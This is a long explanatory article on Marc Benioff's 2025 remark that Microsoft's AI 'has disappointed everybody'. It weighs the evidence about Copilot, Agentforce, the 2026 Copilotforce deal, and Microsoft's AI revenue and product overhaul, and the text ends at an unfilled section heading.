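# Marc Benioff's claim that Microsoft's AI "has disappointed everybody"

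## What Benioff said, when, and in answer to what

Marc Benioff, chief executive of the American software company Salesforce, said on a 10 January 2025 podcast that Microsoft "has disappointed everybody" with its approach to artificial intelligence. He was answering a prediction by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that AI agents would make business software like Salesforce's largely redundant. The two companies compete for the same corporate buyers, and each had an AI product to sell them. They also sometimes cooperate, and in November 2026 they launched a joint product, Copilotforce (Moore, 2026, *Salesforce and Microsoft team up for 'Copilotforce'*).

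### The companies and their products

Salesforce mainly sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to keep records of their customers, sales and support requests. They subscribe to it and use it over the internet, an arrangement called software as a service (SaaS). When Benioff co-founded Salesforce in 1999, businesses still bought programs on disks and installed and upgraded them themselves. He confirmed to Fortune (2024) that the company's first slogan was "the end of software". He is still chair and chief executive, and Salesforce reported revenue of $41.5 billion for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026.

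Microsoft is much larger. It was worth about $3 trillion in March 2025, when Nadella, its chairman and chief executive, spoke at the event recorded in Madrona's *Inside Microsoft's AI Bet*. It makes Windows and the Office programs, and rents out computing power through its cloud service, Azure. It also sells its own CRM as part of Dynamics 365, a family of business applications that Microsoft has said brings in over $5 billion a year. Its best-known move in AI was investing in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

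Microsoft 365 Copilot (Copilot) is Microsoft's paid AI assistant inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. It went on sale in November 2023, according to *Marc Benioff blasts Microsoft's Copilot AI tool as the next 'Clippy'* (Rogelberg, 2024). A worker can ask it in ordinary language to summarise a meeting or draft a reply, for example. Copilot finds relevant files and messages the worker has permission to open, sends them with the request to a large language model (the trained AI system that produces the text), and returns the answer inside the program. Supplying the model with this company material is called grounding. In January 2025, the models behind Copilot came from OpenAI.

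Agentforce is Salesforce's product for building AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over several steps using other software. Copilot mostly responds to employees' requests, whereas an Agentforce agent might take a customer's complaint, look up the order in the CRM and arrange a refund with no employee involved. CRN's *Salesforce's Benioff Says Microsoft AI 'Has Disappointed So Many Customers'* reported that in August 2024 Benioff was already promising agents that customers could set up in minutes, with general release due that October. A second version followed in December. When he compared the two products on the podcast, Copilot had been on sale for fourteen months and Agentforce for about three at most.

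### The remark

The podcast was The Logan Bartlett Show, whose host invests in software companies for the venture capital firm Redpoint Ventures. The show's listing for *EP 127* (2025) dates the episode 10 January 2025 and gives its length as 41 minutes. The chapter marks on the episode's page show Benioff's response to Nadella running from 11:48 to 14:16, just under two and a half minutes.

Windows Central's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says Microsoft "repackaged OpenAI and dropped it into Excel"* quotes Benioff as saying, "Microsoft has disappointed everybody with how they've approached this AI world." ITPro's *A huge disaster* quotes the rest of his remarks at greatest length. In it, Benioff concedes that Microsoft is a "very good" company but calls Copilot a "huge disaster for them from a branding and validation standpoint". That phrase is narrower than the headlines it produced, since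 a product can damage a company's reputation in AI and still be of some use to the people who have it.

A newsletter of 14 January 2025 shortened the sentence to "Microsoft (AI) has disappointed everybody", and this version has spread more widely than the original. It slightly changes the subject, because Benioff was complaining about Microsoft and its approach to AI, including its branding, its dependence on a partner and the quality of individual products.

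Some versions wrongly date the remark to June 2026. Insider Monkey's *The New Clippy* reported a separate attack on Copilot in September 2026, when Benioff called it "the new Clippy" at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference. Clippy was the animated paperclip that offered unwanted help in old versions of Microsoft Office. Benioff had first made the comparison two years earlier.

### Nadella's prediction

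In December 2024 Nadella appeared on BG2, a podcast by the investors Bill Gurley and Brad Gerstner. According to Fisher (2024), in *Microsoft CEO*, they asked whether Microsoft's habit of putting Copilot first would make some existing infrastructure obsolete. Nadella spoke about business applications in general and said that the agent era is "probably where they'll all collapse".

Windows Central's *Hey, why do I need Excel?* quotes Nadella's reasoning at length. He describes such applications as "essentially CRUD databases with a bunch of business logic". CRUD stands for create, read, update and delete, the four operations on a database record, and business logic means the rules for who may perform them and when. Nadella expects these rules to move out of the individual applications and into AI agents, which aren't tied to one application's database and will update several in a single job.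 Once "all the logic" is "in the AI tier", he expects customers to have little reason to keep paying for the particular databases underneath and to start replacing them.

If a firm requires a manager to approve any discount above 20 per cent, its CRM enforces that rule today. When a salesperson enters a discount of 25 per cent in the customer's record, the program holds the order until the manager approves it. In the world Nadella described, an agent would apply the rule instead. The salesperson would tell the agent what the customer wants, and the agent would read the record in the CRM, check stock in another company's system, get the manager's approval and write the order into both. The CRM would then only store data, without anyone opening it, and a firm that needs only storage can choose a supplier on price.

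For Salesforce this is close to a prediction about the whole company. Subscriptions and support brought in $10.7 billion of its $11.2 billion in revenue in the last quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Subscription Insider's *Salesforce FY2026 Results Show Subscription-Led Revenue Base*, so it has a lot to lose if people stop opening the application. In Chicago Booth Review's *Will Salesforce and Adobe Survive the SaaS Apocalypse?*, Marc Knez of the University of Chicago's business school describes the same threat from the user's side: a person looks at one screen, connected to one agent, and the agent operates the tools that person used to subscribe to separately.

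Benioff's reason for targeting Microsoft seems clear enough, though Nadella did not name Salesforce and Hughes, in *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff slams Microsoft Copilot as "a disaster"*, found it unclear for that reason. Nadella was talking about business applications, Salesforce sells little else, and Microsoft was offering to supply the layer that would take over from them. Nadella told the BG2 hosts that Microsoft was building Copilot as "that organizing layer". He also said that Microsoft would do the same thing to its own Dynamics, which makes the prediction more than an attack on a rival, though Microsoft would be risking a much smaller share of its income than Salesforce.

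This also explains why Benioff replied by attacking Copilot. If the agent layer is where customers will spend their money, it matters a great deal who supplies it, and a company whose first big AI product has let its customers down is a weaker candidate. His reply does not address whether agents will absorb business logic, which does not depend on whether customers like an assistant in Excel.

The following month, on Salesforce's quarterly earnings call, Benioff dismissed the end of SaaS as a "Microsoft narrative", according to CRN's *Salesforce Q4 2025 Earnings*. He argued that applications, data and agents have to work together, so the agent layer cannot run by itself. Ivan Landabaso, a partner at the investment firm JME Ventures whom Fisher quotes, found Nadella's idea compelling but expected older systems to persist for years, because companies depend on them and moving the logic out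 is slow. Fisher also noted that Nadella's own example didn't fit the word "collapse", since Nadella described Copilot using Python inside Excel to plan and carry out an analysis, which improves Excel and keeps it in use.

Nothing has collapsed yet. Salesforce's revenue grew 10 per cent in fiscal 2026, and in August 2026 Benioff said that agents' use of its applications had risen sixfold (Millward, 2026, *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says 'Apps Are Not Dying'*). He offered this increase as proof that agents do not kill applications, but it is weaker proof than he made it sound. Nadella said that agents would first read and write CRM records on people's behalf, and that customers would then begin to swap the databases. A count of agents' calls cannot show whether customers will do so.

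### Five claims that evidence can test

Disappointment is a feeling, and no survey will settle whether everybody felt it. But the reasons Benioff gave are mostly claims of fact. Four come from the podcast. The one about data exposure comes from his posts the previous October and is included because it was part of the same ongoing complaint.

1. Customers hardly use Copilot. "I mean, they barely use it," Benioff said, and then only if they have no ChatGPT licence or something similar in front of them. Sales figures cannot test this, since a company may buy ten thousand licences that its staff ignore. The test is how many licence holders use the product in a given week or month, and what they choose when they have both.

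2. Copilot does not change their work. His words were that customers "are not finding themselves transformed". That is a high bar. An assistant could save each worker half an hour a week, and be worth its price, without transforming anyone.

3. Microsoft does not make its own AI. Benioff said that customers should not take the company seriously because "they're not even making the AI themselves". Much hangs on whether "the AI" means the language model alone or also the software that finds the right documents, checks permissions and puts the answer into a spreadsheet.

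4. Copilot exposes company data. In one of the October posts, which Windows Central reproduced, Benioff wrote that Copilot "spills corporate data"; in another, quoted by Fortune (2024), he credited the point to the research firm Gartner. "Spills" could mean that data escapes to outsiders. It could also mean oversharing, where an employee's assistant turns up a salary file that was open to too many colleagues all along. These are different faults with different remedies.

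5. Salesforce does better. "We're out there right now in production with thousands of customers," he said, and Microsoft was "just not at that level". He also cited trillions of AI transactions on Salesforce's systems, which is a measure of volume and says little about whether customers are pleased. A fair test would put to Agentforce the same questions about use and benefit that Benioff put to Copilot.

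These claims can come apart. Copilot could run entirely on other companies' models and still be popular, or be little used and perfectly secure.

### What "everybody" and "Microsoft's AI" could mean

Benioff's claim is best tested as saying that most organisations that paid for Copilot got less from it than they had reason to expect, because a single satisfied customer would make "everybody" literally false. He had been more careful before. In August 2024 he spoke of "so many customers", and in December, three weeks before the podcast, he told Fortune (2024) that Copilot had been a disappointment to "many of our customers", meaning Salesforce's. On the podcast, he again based his claim on conversations with customers. People who tell the head of Salesforce what they think of Microsoft are not a random sample of Copilot's buyers, and some of them may be negotiating a price.

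Even then, "customer" could mean the executive who signs the contract or the employee who gets the licence. The two may disagree, and a company can renew a product that most of its staff never open. Expectations matter too, because the more Microsoft promised for Copilot, the easier it became for a fairly useful product to disappoint.

"Microsoft's AI" can be read even more broadly. Benioff's next words were about Copilot and Excel, so the phrase most naturally means Copilot in the Office programs. But Microsoft also sells GitHub Copilot to programmers and Copilot Studio to companies that want to build agents, and it rents computing power and AI models to other businesses through Azure. It now trains its own models too, called MAI, and released seven new ones at its developer conference in 2026. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*,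 recorded at that conference, Nadella described dividing the company's computing capacity between the cloud business, Microsoft's own applications and research. He said that the cloud side was short of supply and turning some business away. Nadella has an interest in saying this, but if Microsoft cannot meet demand for its cloud AI, that part of its AI has not disappointed everybody.

On the widest reading of the remark, Benioff's own evidence counts against it. His evidence that Copilot had failed was that customers preferred ChatGPT, which is an OpenAI product. Microsoft had put $10 billion into OpenAI by Hughes's figure and $13 billion by Rogelberg's. OpenAI is also a major tenant of Microsoft's cloud, as Nadella agreed in the same interview.

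Benioff was judging the Copilot of January 2025, which ran on OpenAI's models. Parekh (2026) recounted in *AI* that Microsoft had moved Copilot to a mix of models from several companies by October 2026. A figure from 2026 may therefore show that Copilot has improved without showing that Benioff was wrong when he spoke.

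## Benioff's case against Copilot

Benioff mainly argues that an AI assistant is only as good as the company information behind it, and that Copilot has the wrong information or too little. He said in a December 2024 interview, reported in Brady's *Salesforce's Marc Benioff bashes Microsoft — again* (2024), that "you have to ground it in data and metadata". He said the assistant also needs the company's workflow, and that Copilot has none of these.

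### The argument

Metadata consists of the labels and rules that give a record its meaning and link it to other records. Suppose a sales manager asks which large customers may not renew this quarter. Used on its own, Copilot searches the manager's emails, chats and files. It might find a six-week-old spreadsheet and a friendly email from a customer who has since complained, and it will write a fluent answer from those.

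The CRM holds each contract's renewal date, any open complaints and a status code. Its metadata define code 3 as "customer has given notice", and its access rules limit the manager to one region. An AI system working from these records can give an up-to-date answer. It can also act on that answer by booking a call or requesting a discount, because the CRM already contains the procedures for both.

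A company that wants the same from an office assistant has to connect the CRM itself, explain its fields to the model, and reproduce its access rules so that a junior salesperson doesn't see a colleague's accounts. Rogelberg reported that Benioff called the results "science projects" and said companies were tired of buying them. Benioff also complained that Microsoft was making customers train and retrain their own models. That complaint is weaker, because Copilot gives relevant documents to a ready-made model that the customer doesn't have to train. It better fits companies that build a custom model with Microsoft's other tools.

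According to Benioff, Agentforce has access to the customer's records from the start. On the podcast Rapid Response (transcript in Masters of Scale's *Marc Benioff*), he credited its accuracy to a large and a small model working together, a search step that adds relevant material to each request, and the customer's own data and metadata. He said Salesforce held 230 petabytes of such data, which he called an "unfair advantage".

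The argument is strong for sales and customer service, where the answer is usually in a customer record, but much weaker for the office work that Copilot mainly does. An assistant needs the transcript to summarise a meeting and the original text to redraft a memo, and in a company that uses Office and Teams, Microsoft's software already stores both.

Microsoft had also begun to fill the gap before Benioff started complaining about it. In early 2024 it put Copilot for Sales and Copilot for Service on general release as add-ons for companies that already had a CRM. Copilot for Sales worked with Salesforce as well as with Microsoft's own Dynamics 365. Microsoft said it read and updated Salesforce records directly, using a digital token tied to the user's Salesforce permissions. A company could therefore have its customer data in Copilot if it paid an extra $20 per user per month for Copilot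 for Sales, on top of $30 for Copilot itself. Benioff's description fits the ordinary Copilot licence but not everything Microsoft was selling.

### The attacks, 2024 to 2026

Benioff's attacks began on Salesforce's earnings call in August 2024, when he said customers were disappointed with Copilot because "they're not getting the accuracy and the response that they want". *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says Microsoft Copilot has disappointed many customers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) does not quote him naming any of them. He did name customers when he praised his own product, telling CNBC that the payroll company ADP, the booking service OpenTable and the Wyndham hotel chain were already using Agentforce. The difference may be innocent, since few companies want to complain publicly about a supplier they still depend on, but without names nobody can check his claim with the customers.

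Benioff compared Copilot to Clippy in September 2024, in a Bloomberg interview during Dreamforce. Microsoft had introduced the paperclip in the 1990s to give tips on grammar and saving files, and Rogelberg describes it as "almost universally hated". The analogy is only partly apt, because Clippy's main fault was interrupting people and Copilot mostly waits for a request. Benioff meant that customers had "not gotten value" from Copilot, but he offered no evidence beyond saying "we all know now".

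On Rapid Response that autumn, Benioff also accused Microsoft of a "tremendous disservice" to the industry and to AI research. He said he hadn't found one customer whose work Copilot had transformed, and added, "I don't think Copilot will be around." The only case he described in any detail was about Agentforce. He said a friend, the chief technology officer of a very large medical company, had phoned to tell him how many patient inquiries Agentforce was resolving. He named neither the friend nor the company.

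Benioff repeated the attack on X on 17 October, in a post reproduced in *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff blasts rival Microsoft’s ‘disappointing’ Copilot* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). He now called Copilot "Clippy 2.0" and said it did not deliver "any level of accuracy". The accuracy claim can hardly be literally true, since Copilot summarises meetings. In the post he also cited Gartner on data exposure. Business Insider reported that he had also cited a Gartner survey of IT leaders, few of whom had moved from a Copilot pilot to wide adoption. Apart from these references to Gartner, almost everything he offered came from his own conversations.

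When Microsoft announced that companies would be able to build autonomous agents in Copilot Studio, Benioff said the company was in "panic mode" and lacked the data to make them work. In January 2025 he told Logan Bartlett's podcast that Microsoft had disappointed everybody. In an interview with the investment site Motley Fool, which seems to date from shortly afterwards, he also called Microsoft an "OpenAI reseller". Windows Central's *Salesforce CEO claims Microsoft repackaged ChatGPT as Copilot* quotes him as saying that customers had to "DIY" the product into complicated company systems, and that this had "not exactly worked". The figures he gave were for sales of Agentforce and are not evidence about Copilot. Frank Shaw, Microsoft's head of communications, dismissed the attacks as "all about marketing, less about truth or substance".

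In June 2025, Benioff told Bloomberg that "we had to make it clear" how Salesforce's message differed from Microsoft's (Fisher, 2025, *Elon Musk Questions the Name ‘Salesforce’*). He said Microsoft was promising a Copilot revolution that customers were "not connecting with", while Salesforce was offering agents. He also admitted that Salesforce's own AI was only about 93 per cent accurate, though he thought this "pretty good" and well above other vendors, which he said could not match Salesforce's data and metadata. The figure means little without details of the test, but by admitting to errors, he conceded that working from customer records doesn't eliminate the fault he found in Copilot.

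On 3 February 2026, Benioff repeated the insult in an X post advertising a new version of Slackbot, the assistant inside Salesforce's workplace chat service, Slack. "Tired of Microsoft Copilot as Clippy 2.0?" he asked. The post, which CX Today reproduced, named Anthropic's Claude as the underlying model and promised an end to "app chaos". The pitch again relied on customer data, now including Slack conversations as well as Salesforce records. Salesforce said Slackbot could draw on both to write a briefing before a customer call. The user CX Today quoted from the company's release, a Salesforce account executive, was pleased to no longer have to ask around in ten different channels.

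Benioff repeated the Clippy insult at Dreamforce in September 2026, while launching AIforce. *Salesforce Dreamforce 2026* (Millward, 2026) describes AIforce as a layer that connects a company's data and workflows to AI tools. In 2024 Benioff was telling customers to use Agentforce instead of Copilot. By 2026 he was also selling them a way to put Salesforce's data into other companies' assistants.

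### A competitor's testimony

Salesforce stood to gain from nearly all of these statements. Benioff made the first a few weeks before he presented Agentforce at Dreamforce 2024, and the October ones shortly before 25 October, when he had said Agentforce would be released. The December interview appeared in the week he announced Agentforce 2.0 and said he would hire 2,000 people to sell it.

The rivalry between Microsoft and Salesforce predates Agentforce and extends beyond it. Microsoft's Dynamics 365 competes directly with Salesforce's CRM, and Microsoft has also tried to win over Salesforce's customers. In March 2025 it launched two sales agents that worked with either company's records, along with a programme to help businesses "migrate off legacy CRM vendors". GeekWire's *Microsoft unveils AI agents for sales striking back at Salesforce* noted that Microsoft didn't name Salesforce when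 describing the programme. Salesforce's Slack also competes with Microsoft's Teams in workplace chat. This matters more now that there are AI assistants, because the program employees keep open all day is the obvious place to put one.

Benioff's interest makes his claim less informative, though not necessarily wrong, because he would probably have made it anyway. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Copilot is letting most of its buyers down. If a rival's chief executive has a 90 per cent chance of attacking Copilot when it is failing and an 80 per cent chance when it is doing well, hearing the attack should raise their estimate to about 53 per cent. Suppose instead that an independent survey has an 80 per cent chance of finding widespread disappointment if Copilot is failing and a 20 per cent chance if it is not. A bad result from that survey should raise the estimate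 from 50 to 80 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it would be a mistake either to believe Benioff because he sounds sure or to dismiss the claim because he made it.

Benioff does have some knowledge to draw on, because many companies buy from both Microsoft and Salesforce, and their executives talk to him. By the same reasoning, what he says against his own interest, such as the 93 per cent figure, carries more weight.

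### Copilotforce

On 17 November 2026, two months after the latest Clippy jibe, Microsoft and Salesforce announced Copilotforce at Ignite, Microsoft's annual conference. The main part of Copilotforce is a plugin called Salesforce in Copilot, with more than 38 ready-made sales skills. A salesperson writing an email or preparing for a call can review current deals, draft a follow-up and carry out sales tasks in Salesforce without leaving Microsoft's software.

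At launch, the plugin was in public preview and a version of Salesforce's sales software inside Teams was still in a pilot, according to overfeed.news' *Microsoft and Salesforce Launch Copilotforce, Tie Customer Data into Microsoft AI* (2026). The companies also linked their data platforms so that customers can query information held in one from the other without copying it. The link from Microsoft's platform into Salesforce's was generally available, and the reverse link was in preview.

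The division of control is close to the one Benioff had been arguing for. Salesforce decides who may see customer data and applies its business rules, while Microsoft's existing compliance controls cover messages and documents. The AI can change something in the CRM only if the user confirms the change and it passes Salesforce's usual checks. The Taiwanese report *微軟結盟Salesforce推Copilotforce 整合雙方AI與CRM資料* (葉, 2026) gives these details and the companies' statements.

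Judson Althoff, who runs Microsoft's commercial business, said that AI is only as powerful as the data and context beneath it. Benioff had made much the same point. Speaking for Salesforce, its president, Miguel Milano, said the deal put the company into the interface with the widest reach in business software. Julie Sweet, chief executive of the consulting firm Accenture, the pilot customer, said it had rolled out Copilot to more than 740,000 people and had 55,000 Salesforce users. That ratio, about thirteen to one, largely explains why Salesforce would want to be inside a product its chief executive had dismissed.

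葉's report does not quote Benioff. His most closely related comments came earlier, on the August 2026 earnings call, where, according to Millward, he said that the most advanced AI models were supposed to eliminate the need for CRM but instead "depend on it". Copilotforce fits that view because it supplies Copilot with the customer records, business rules and permissions that he had always said it lacked. Salesforce could therefore sign the deal without retracting the argument. His prediction is harder to defend, since Copilot is still around and Salesforce is now building for the people who have it.

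Salesforce has announced similar products for Copilot's rivals, so the deal isn't a special endorsement of Copilot. In August, Salesforce (2026) had announced Claudeforce with Anthropic, starting with a very similar plugin that had 37 sales skills. On 2 December, Salesforce (2026) followed with ChatGPTforce, which brings its records into OpenAI's chatbot. Salesforce evidently wants its data behind whichever assistant a customer prefers. Microsoft is also still competing with Salesforce. Less than six weeks before the Copilotforce announcement, Teper (2026) promoted Dynamics 365 inside Copilot and Teams in a post on Microsoft's own blog, *Bringing CRM into the flow of work and agents into business process*.

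Copilotforce partly fits Nadella's prediction about business applications. A salesperson can now do much of the job in Copilot and open Salesforce less often, which ought to worry Benioff. But the business logic, which Nadella expected to move into the AI layer, has so far stayed in Salesforce.

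## Microsoft's case for Copilot

Microsoft has mostly answered Benioff with figures about its customers. When he accused the company of doing a "tremendous disservice" in October 2024, it pointed Fortune to data showing that nearly 60 per cent of Fortune 500 companies used Copilot. *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff claims Microsoft has done a ‘tremendous disservice’* (Berger, 2024) reports that the same data showed that the number of Copilot customers had grown by more than 60 per cent in a quarter and that the number of people using it daily at work had nearly doubled.

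### The Fortune 500 figure

The share of Fortune 500 companies using Copilot, 60 per cent, doesn't show how many licences each company bought or whether it liked the product. Sixty per cent is 300 companies, which would have 3,000 licences if each bought ten to try Copilot, and three million if each bought ten thousand. Ten licences cost $300 a month at the list price, which a company of that size would hardly notice. A company that tried Copilot and disliked it would still count as a user until it cancelled.

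The growth figures are a little more useful. If daily users nearly doubled while customers grew by 60 per cent, the average customer had up to 25 per cent more daily users than three months before. That is some evidence against Benioff's claim that customers "barely use it". But a customer could get the same increase by buying more licences, without existing users opening Copilot more often. Microsoft also didn't give Fortune a starting number, so daily use could have nearly doubled and still be low.

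Microsoft still cites this kind of figure. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) said that over 90 per cent of the Fortune 500 used GitHub, its service for storing and sharing code. It now also publishes the number of paid Copilot seats, which had passed 30 million by that call, and names large buyers such as the bank HSBC, which committed to 200,000 seats.

### Azure and the AI revenue figures

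Microsoft's better reply is that Copilot is only part of its AI. Benioff complained about how the company had "approached this AI world", and much of that approach is renting computing power and models to other businesses through Azure. Azure's revenue rose 48 per cent in the quarter that ended in September 2026, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results. It had passed $100 billion in the fiscal year that ended in June.

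However, Azure also runs ordinary websites and databases, so not all of its growth comes from AI. Microsoft used to tell investors how much did, and Directions on Microsoft (2025), a research firm that follows the company, found it odd that the results for the quarter to June 2025 left this out. "Microsoft Cloud", which brought in $63.9 billion in the September 2026 quarter, is an even broader category. It includes Azure, Microsoft 365, Dynamics 365 and parts of GitHub and LinkedIn, so its revenue includes money from companies that pay for Outlook but have never bought Copilot.

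Microsoft has occasionally reported its AI revenue separately, as an annual run rate (revenue from a recent period scaled up to a full year). Less than three weeks after Benioff's podcast, Nadella said it was $13 billion, up 175 per cent from a year earlier, in an earnings call that Fortune (2025) transcribed. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported $37 billion, up 123 per cent. That was about a ninth of the company's revenue at the time.

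Nadella gave the April total without listing the products in it. The Decoder's *Microsoft says AI revenue is growing faster than any other product* had reported in October 2024 that Azure was the main source of AI revenue and that Copilot also contributed. A regulatory filing in the summer of 2026 showed that Microsoft had booked $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June, which Bloomberg estimated was around 70 per cent of all its AI revenue, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*. The percentage is approximate because Microsoft hadn't updated its AI total in July. Bloomberg assumed that growth had continued at 123 per cent and arrived at about $34 billion for the year.

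OpenAI pays Microsoft for computing and the cost of building models, and also gives it a share of revenue. 杨 reported in *微软AI营收严重依赖OpenAI，营收占比或达70%* that a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed the $24.1 billion covers both sales to OpenAI and the revenue share. Bloomberg estimates that all other customers of Microsoft's AI products, including Copilot, brought in roughly $10 billion combined.

The headline total is therefore a poor answer to Benioff, because it rises when customers choose ChatGPT over Copilot, as he said they did. It does show that Microsoft chose a good partner and can supply it on a huge scale, which is a kind of success in AI, but it is little evidence of what people think of the assistant in Excel.

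Azure's other customers provide more relevant evidence. Foundry, the Azure service that companies use to choose AI models and build agents, had 100,000 customers by July 2026, and its revenue had more than doubled in a year. On the April earnings call, Microsoft (2026) said the drug company Bayer had used Foundry to build an agent platform with more than 20,000 monthly active users. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*.

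Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply. The shortage makes sales weaker evidence of satisfaction, because a company that badly needs computing power will buy it from a supplier it dislikes. Still, 100,000 customers and doubling revenue are hard to reconcile with Benioff's claim that Microsoft's AI has disappointed everybody.

Nadella has stressed this breadth. On the October earnings call, he said that a cloud provider that depends on "four customers who buy a lot of capacity" is not a business (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). If Bloomberg is right, Microsoft's AI revenue depends mostly on one customer. But its total cloud revenue is much more varied. Hood said in July that nearly 90 per cent of it came from customers other than the companies building the most advanced models.

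### GitHub Copilot

GitHub Copilot, the separate product for programmers, had 50 million users by July 2026, though Nadella did not say how many of them pay. He also said its revenue had accelerated by over 60 per cent on the previous quarter. Some of that increase probably came from Microsoft's move to charging by use in June.

The best evidence that people use Copilot comes from Microsoft's costs. Hood told investors in April and July that growing use of GitHub Copilot was holding down profit margins in the division that includes Azure. Every request takes computing power, and under the old flat price a heavy user cost Microsoft more without paying more. Satya Nadella admitted in an interview on the Latent Space podcast that Microsoft had set the price per user before it understood how intensively people would use agents. Microsoft has no reason to invent this problem, and wouldn't have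 it if customers were leaving their licences idle.

But GitHub Copilot has disappointed some people too. When Stratechery's interviewer suggested that it had been first to market and was now trying to catch up, Nadella largely agreed. Copilot began by completing code as programmers typed, and Microsoft then added a chat window and the ability to take on tasks. Then, he said, Anthropic "showed up with a model" and a different approach, in which an agent does a programming job in repeated steps. Nadella also wished Microsoft had better anticipated how much work coding agents would bring to GitHub, whose reliability had suffered. He said unhappy users should expect more of the company.

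### Nadella's defence in June 2026

Nadella gave the Stratechery and Latent Space interviews around Build, Microsoft's annual developer conference. When Stratechery asked whether he was happy with the company's competitive position, he avoided a yes or no, since being happy would suggest a lack of ambition. He then argued that people were judging the position the wrong way, by treating AI as a race to own the best model. He thinks Microsoft should provide a platform on which other companies build their own AI.

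Nadella argues that a company's main advantage is what its people know about doing the work. AI models can learn this from fairly few examples, so a company that does everything through one supplier's model may end up giving its advantage away. To avoid that, he says, it needs its own private tests of what good work looks like and its own records of how agents and employees did the work. It also needs a "harness", the software that connects a model to data and tools, which should work with any model. By his test, a company is in control if it can replace one model with another and keep improving on its private tests. He thinks businesses already trust Microsoft to supply this kind of platform, as it did with Windows, on which companies like Adobe built large businesses.

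Suppose an insurer uses an agent to assess claims. It keeps a few hundred past claims marked by its best assessors and tests every new model on them. When a cheaper model scores as well as the old one, the insurer switches models but leaves its marked claims and records where they are, and Microsoft is paid for the platform whichever model the insurer uses.

This strategy is sensible, and Foundry's growth suggests that some customers want it. But Microsoft also has a motive to believe in it, since it doesn't have the leading model. The strategy also doesn't address the question Benioff raised, because an insurer could be delighted with Foundry while its staff ignore the Copilot button in Word.

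Nadella came close to agreeing with Benioff's diagnosis of Copilot. Benioff had been saying since 2024 that an assistant is only as good as the company information behind it. Nadella told Latent Space that the industry had perhaps underestimated how complex it would be to make AI deliver value in real workplaces, and he called the amount of work needed to prepare a company's context for AI a "hard lesson" of the previous two years.

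Microsoft's solution is Work IQ, which lets agents search and reason over the emails, meetings, chats and files in Microsoft 365. Nadella said this data was perhaps a company's most important database, but nobody had been able to use it as one because only Microsoft's own applications could reach it. In his example, he asks an agent to review last week's design meetings and suggest changes to a piece of software. In April, Microsoft put the data behind Work IQ at more than 17 exabytes, over seventy times the 230 petabytes that Benioff had called an unfair advantage. Neither number is much use for comparing the products, since an assistant needs the right record and most old email is irrelevant to any given question. But Microsoft clearly has a great deal of company information, which weakens Benioff's suggestion that Copilot lacks data altogether.

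Nadella had also softened the prediction that started the argument. Eighteen months after saying that business applications would probably collapse, he told Stratechery that "software is alive". He told Latent Space that the data structures beneath business applications were worth keeping and that he wanted agents to have access to the existing business logic. He now thought companies had to change how they package and charge for them. This is much closer to Benioff's view that applications, data and agents have to work together. Copilotforce, which the two companies announced five months later, follows the same pattern.

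### The overhaul of Copilot

Microsoft's actions in 2026 suggested less confidence than its replies. In March, Nadella put Jacob Andreou, who had previously led product at Snap, which makes Snapchat, in charge of Copilot after only a year at the company. *The 33-year-old executive Satya Nadella is trusting to save Microsoft’s AI strategy* (Herrera, 2026) described the promotion as a sign of Nadella's urgency to improve a struggling product at a company that had fallen behind after an early lead. Earlier in the year, Andreou's team had built an agent called Copilot Tasks, which he tested by having it order a cheeseburger to his flat. The team built it in about two months, a speed that impressed Nadella.

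Andreou told Fortune that "the moment we're in is about focus and urgency", and that AI was changing too fast for the old six- to twelve-month plans. He cut surplus versions of Copilot and merged the teams working on the consumer and business products. The cuts suggest Microsoft itself thought it had too many Copilots, which partly supports Benioff's complaint about the branding.

By October 2026 another executive, Charles Lamanna, was running Office and Copilot. His organisation had more than tripled in a year, to about 25,000 people. The technology site The Information described his rise in *How Microsoft's New Office Chief Fixed Copilot and Won Over Nadella*, which Parekh summarised. According to the article, customers complained in the summer of 2025 that Copilot was buggy and weak at automating spreadsheets and presentations. Lamanna proposed paying for Anthropic's models as well as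 using OpenAI's, and persuaded Nadella with demonstrations in which Anthropic's models did better at the maths in Excel and made more attractive slides.

An executive who gets the credit for fixing a product benefits if people believe it was badly broken, so this account also deserves some caution. But it fits with what Microsoft has told investors. Nadella said in July 2026 that Copilot's user satisfaction scores had doubled over three quarters, and in October that they had risen by nearly another 20 per cent. He presented these gains as good news, but they also suggest that the earlier scores were low. If the scale runs from zero to some maximum, the scores must have started at no more than about 42 per cent of that maximum. Microsoft hasn't published the scale, so this is only a rough inference. The low point would have been in the autumn of 2025, just after the complaints that The Information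 reported.

The overhaul therefore supports Benioff's criticism of the earlier product fairly well. The complaints date from about six months after the podcast, but Copilot probably wasn't good in January 2025 and then got worse. Parekh had noted as early as September 2024 that budgets and bugs were slowing its adoption. Benioff was probably describing a real problem when he said that customers weren't getting the accuracy they wanted.

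Benioff was less clearly right about the cause of the disappointment. He blamed missing customer records and workflow, but the customers in The Information's report complained about bugs and about spreadsheet and slide work, which a CRM does little to help. Lamanna's remedy was a better model for those tasks. Connecting Copilot to Salesforce would not have corrected its arithmetic, though Nadella's remarks about context suggest that Benioff was partly right.

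A reorganisation is also weaker evidence than a complaint, because companies overhaul products that are doing reasonably well when competitors improve faster. Andreou himself attributed the change to the pace of competition. Nadella might have wanted new leadership once ChatGPT and Claude began offering rival agents to businesses, even if Copilot had pleased most of its buyers.

The overhaul does little to support Benioff's criticism of the present Copilot. It shows that Microsoft recognised a problem and tried to fix it, and the evidence since then, nearly all of it from Microsoft, suggests that Copilot has improved. Copilot had more than five times as many daily users in the September 2026 quarter as a year earlier, though a product with more licences would have more users in any case. Benioff called Copilot "the new Clippy" again that September, before Microsoft released the redesigned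 app that combines its chat and agent features in October.

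## Whether customers buy Copilot and use it

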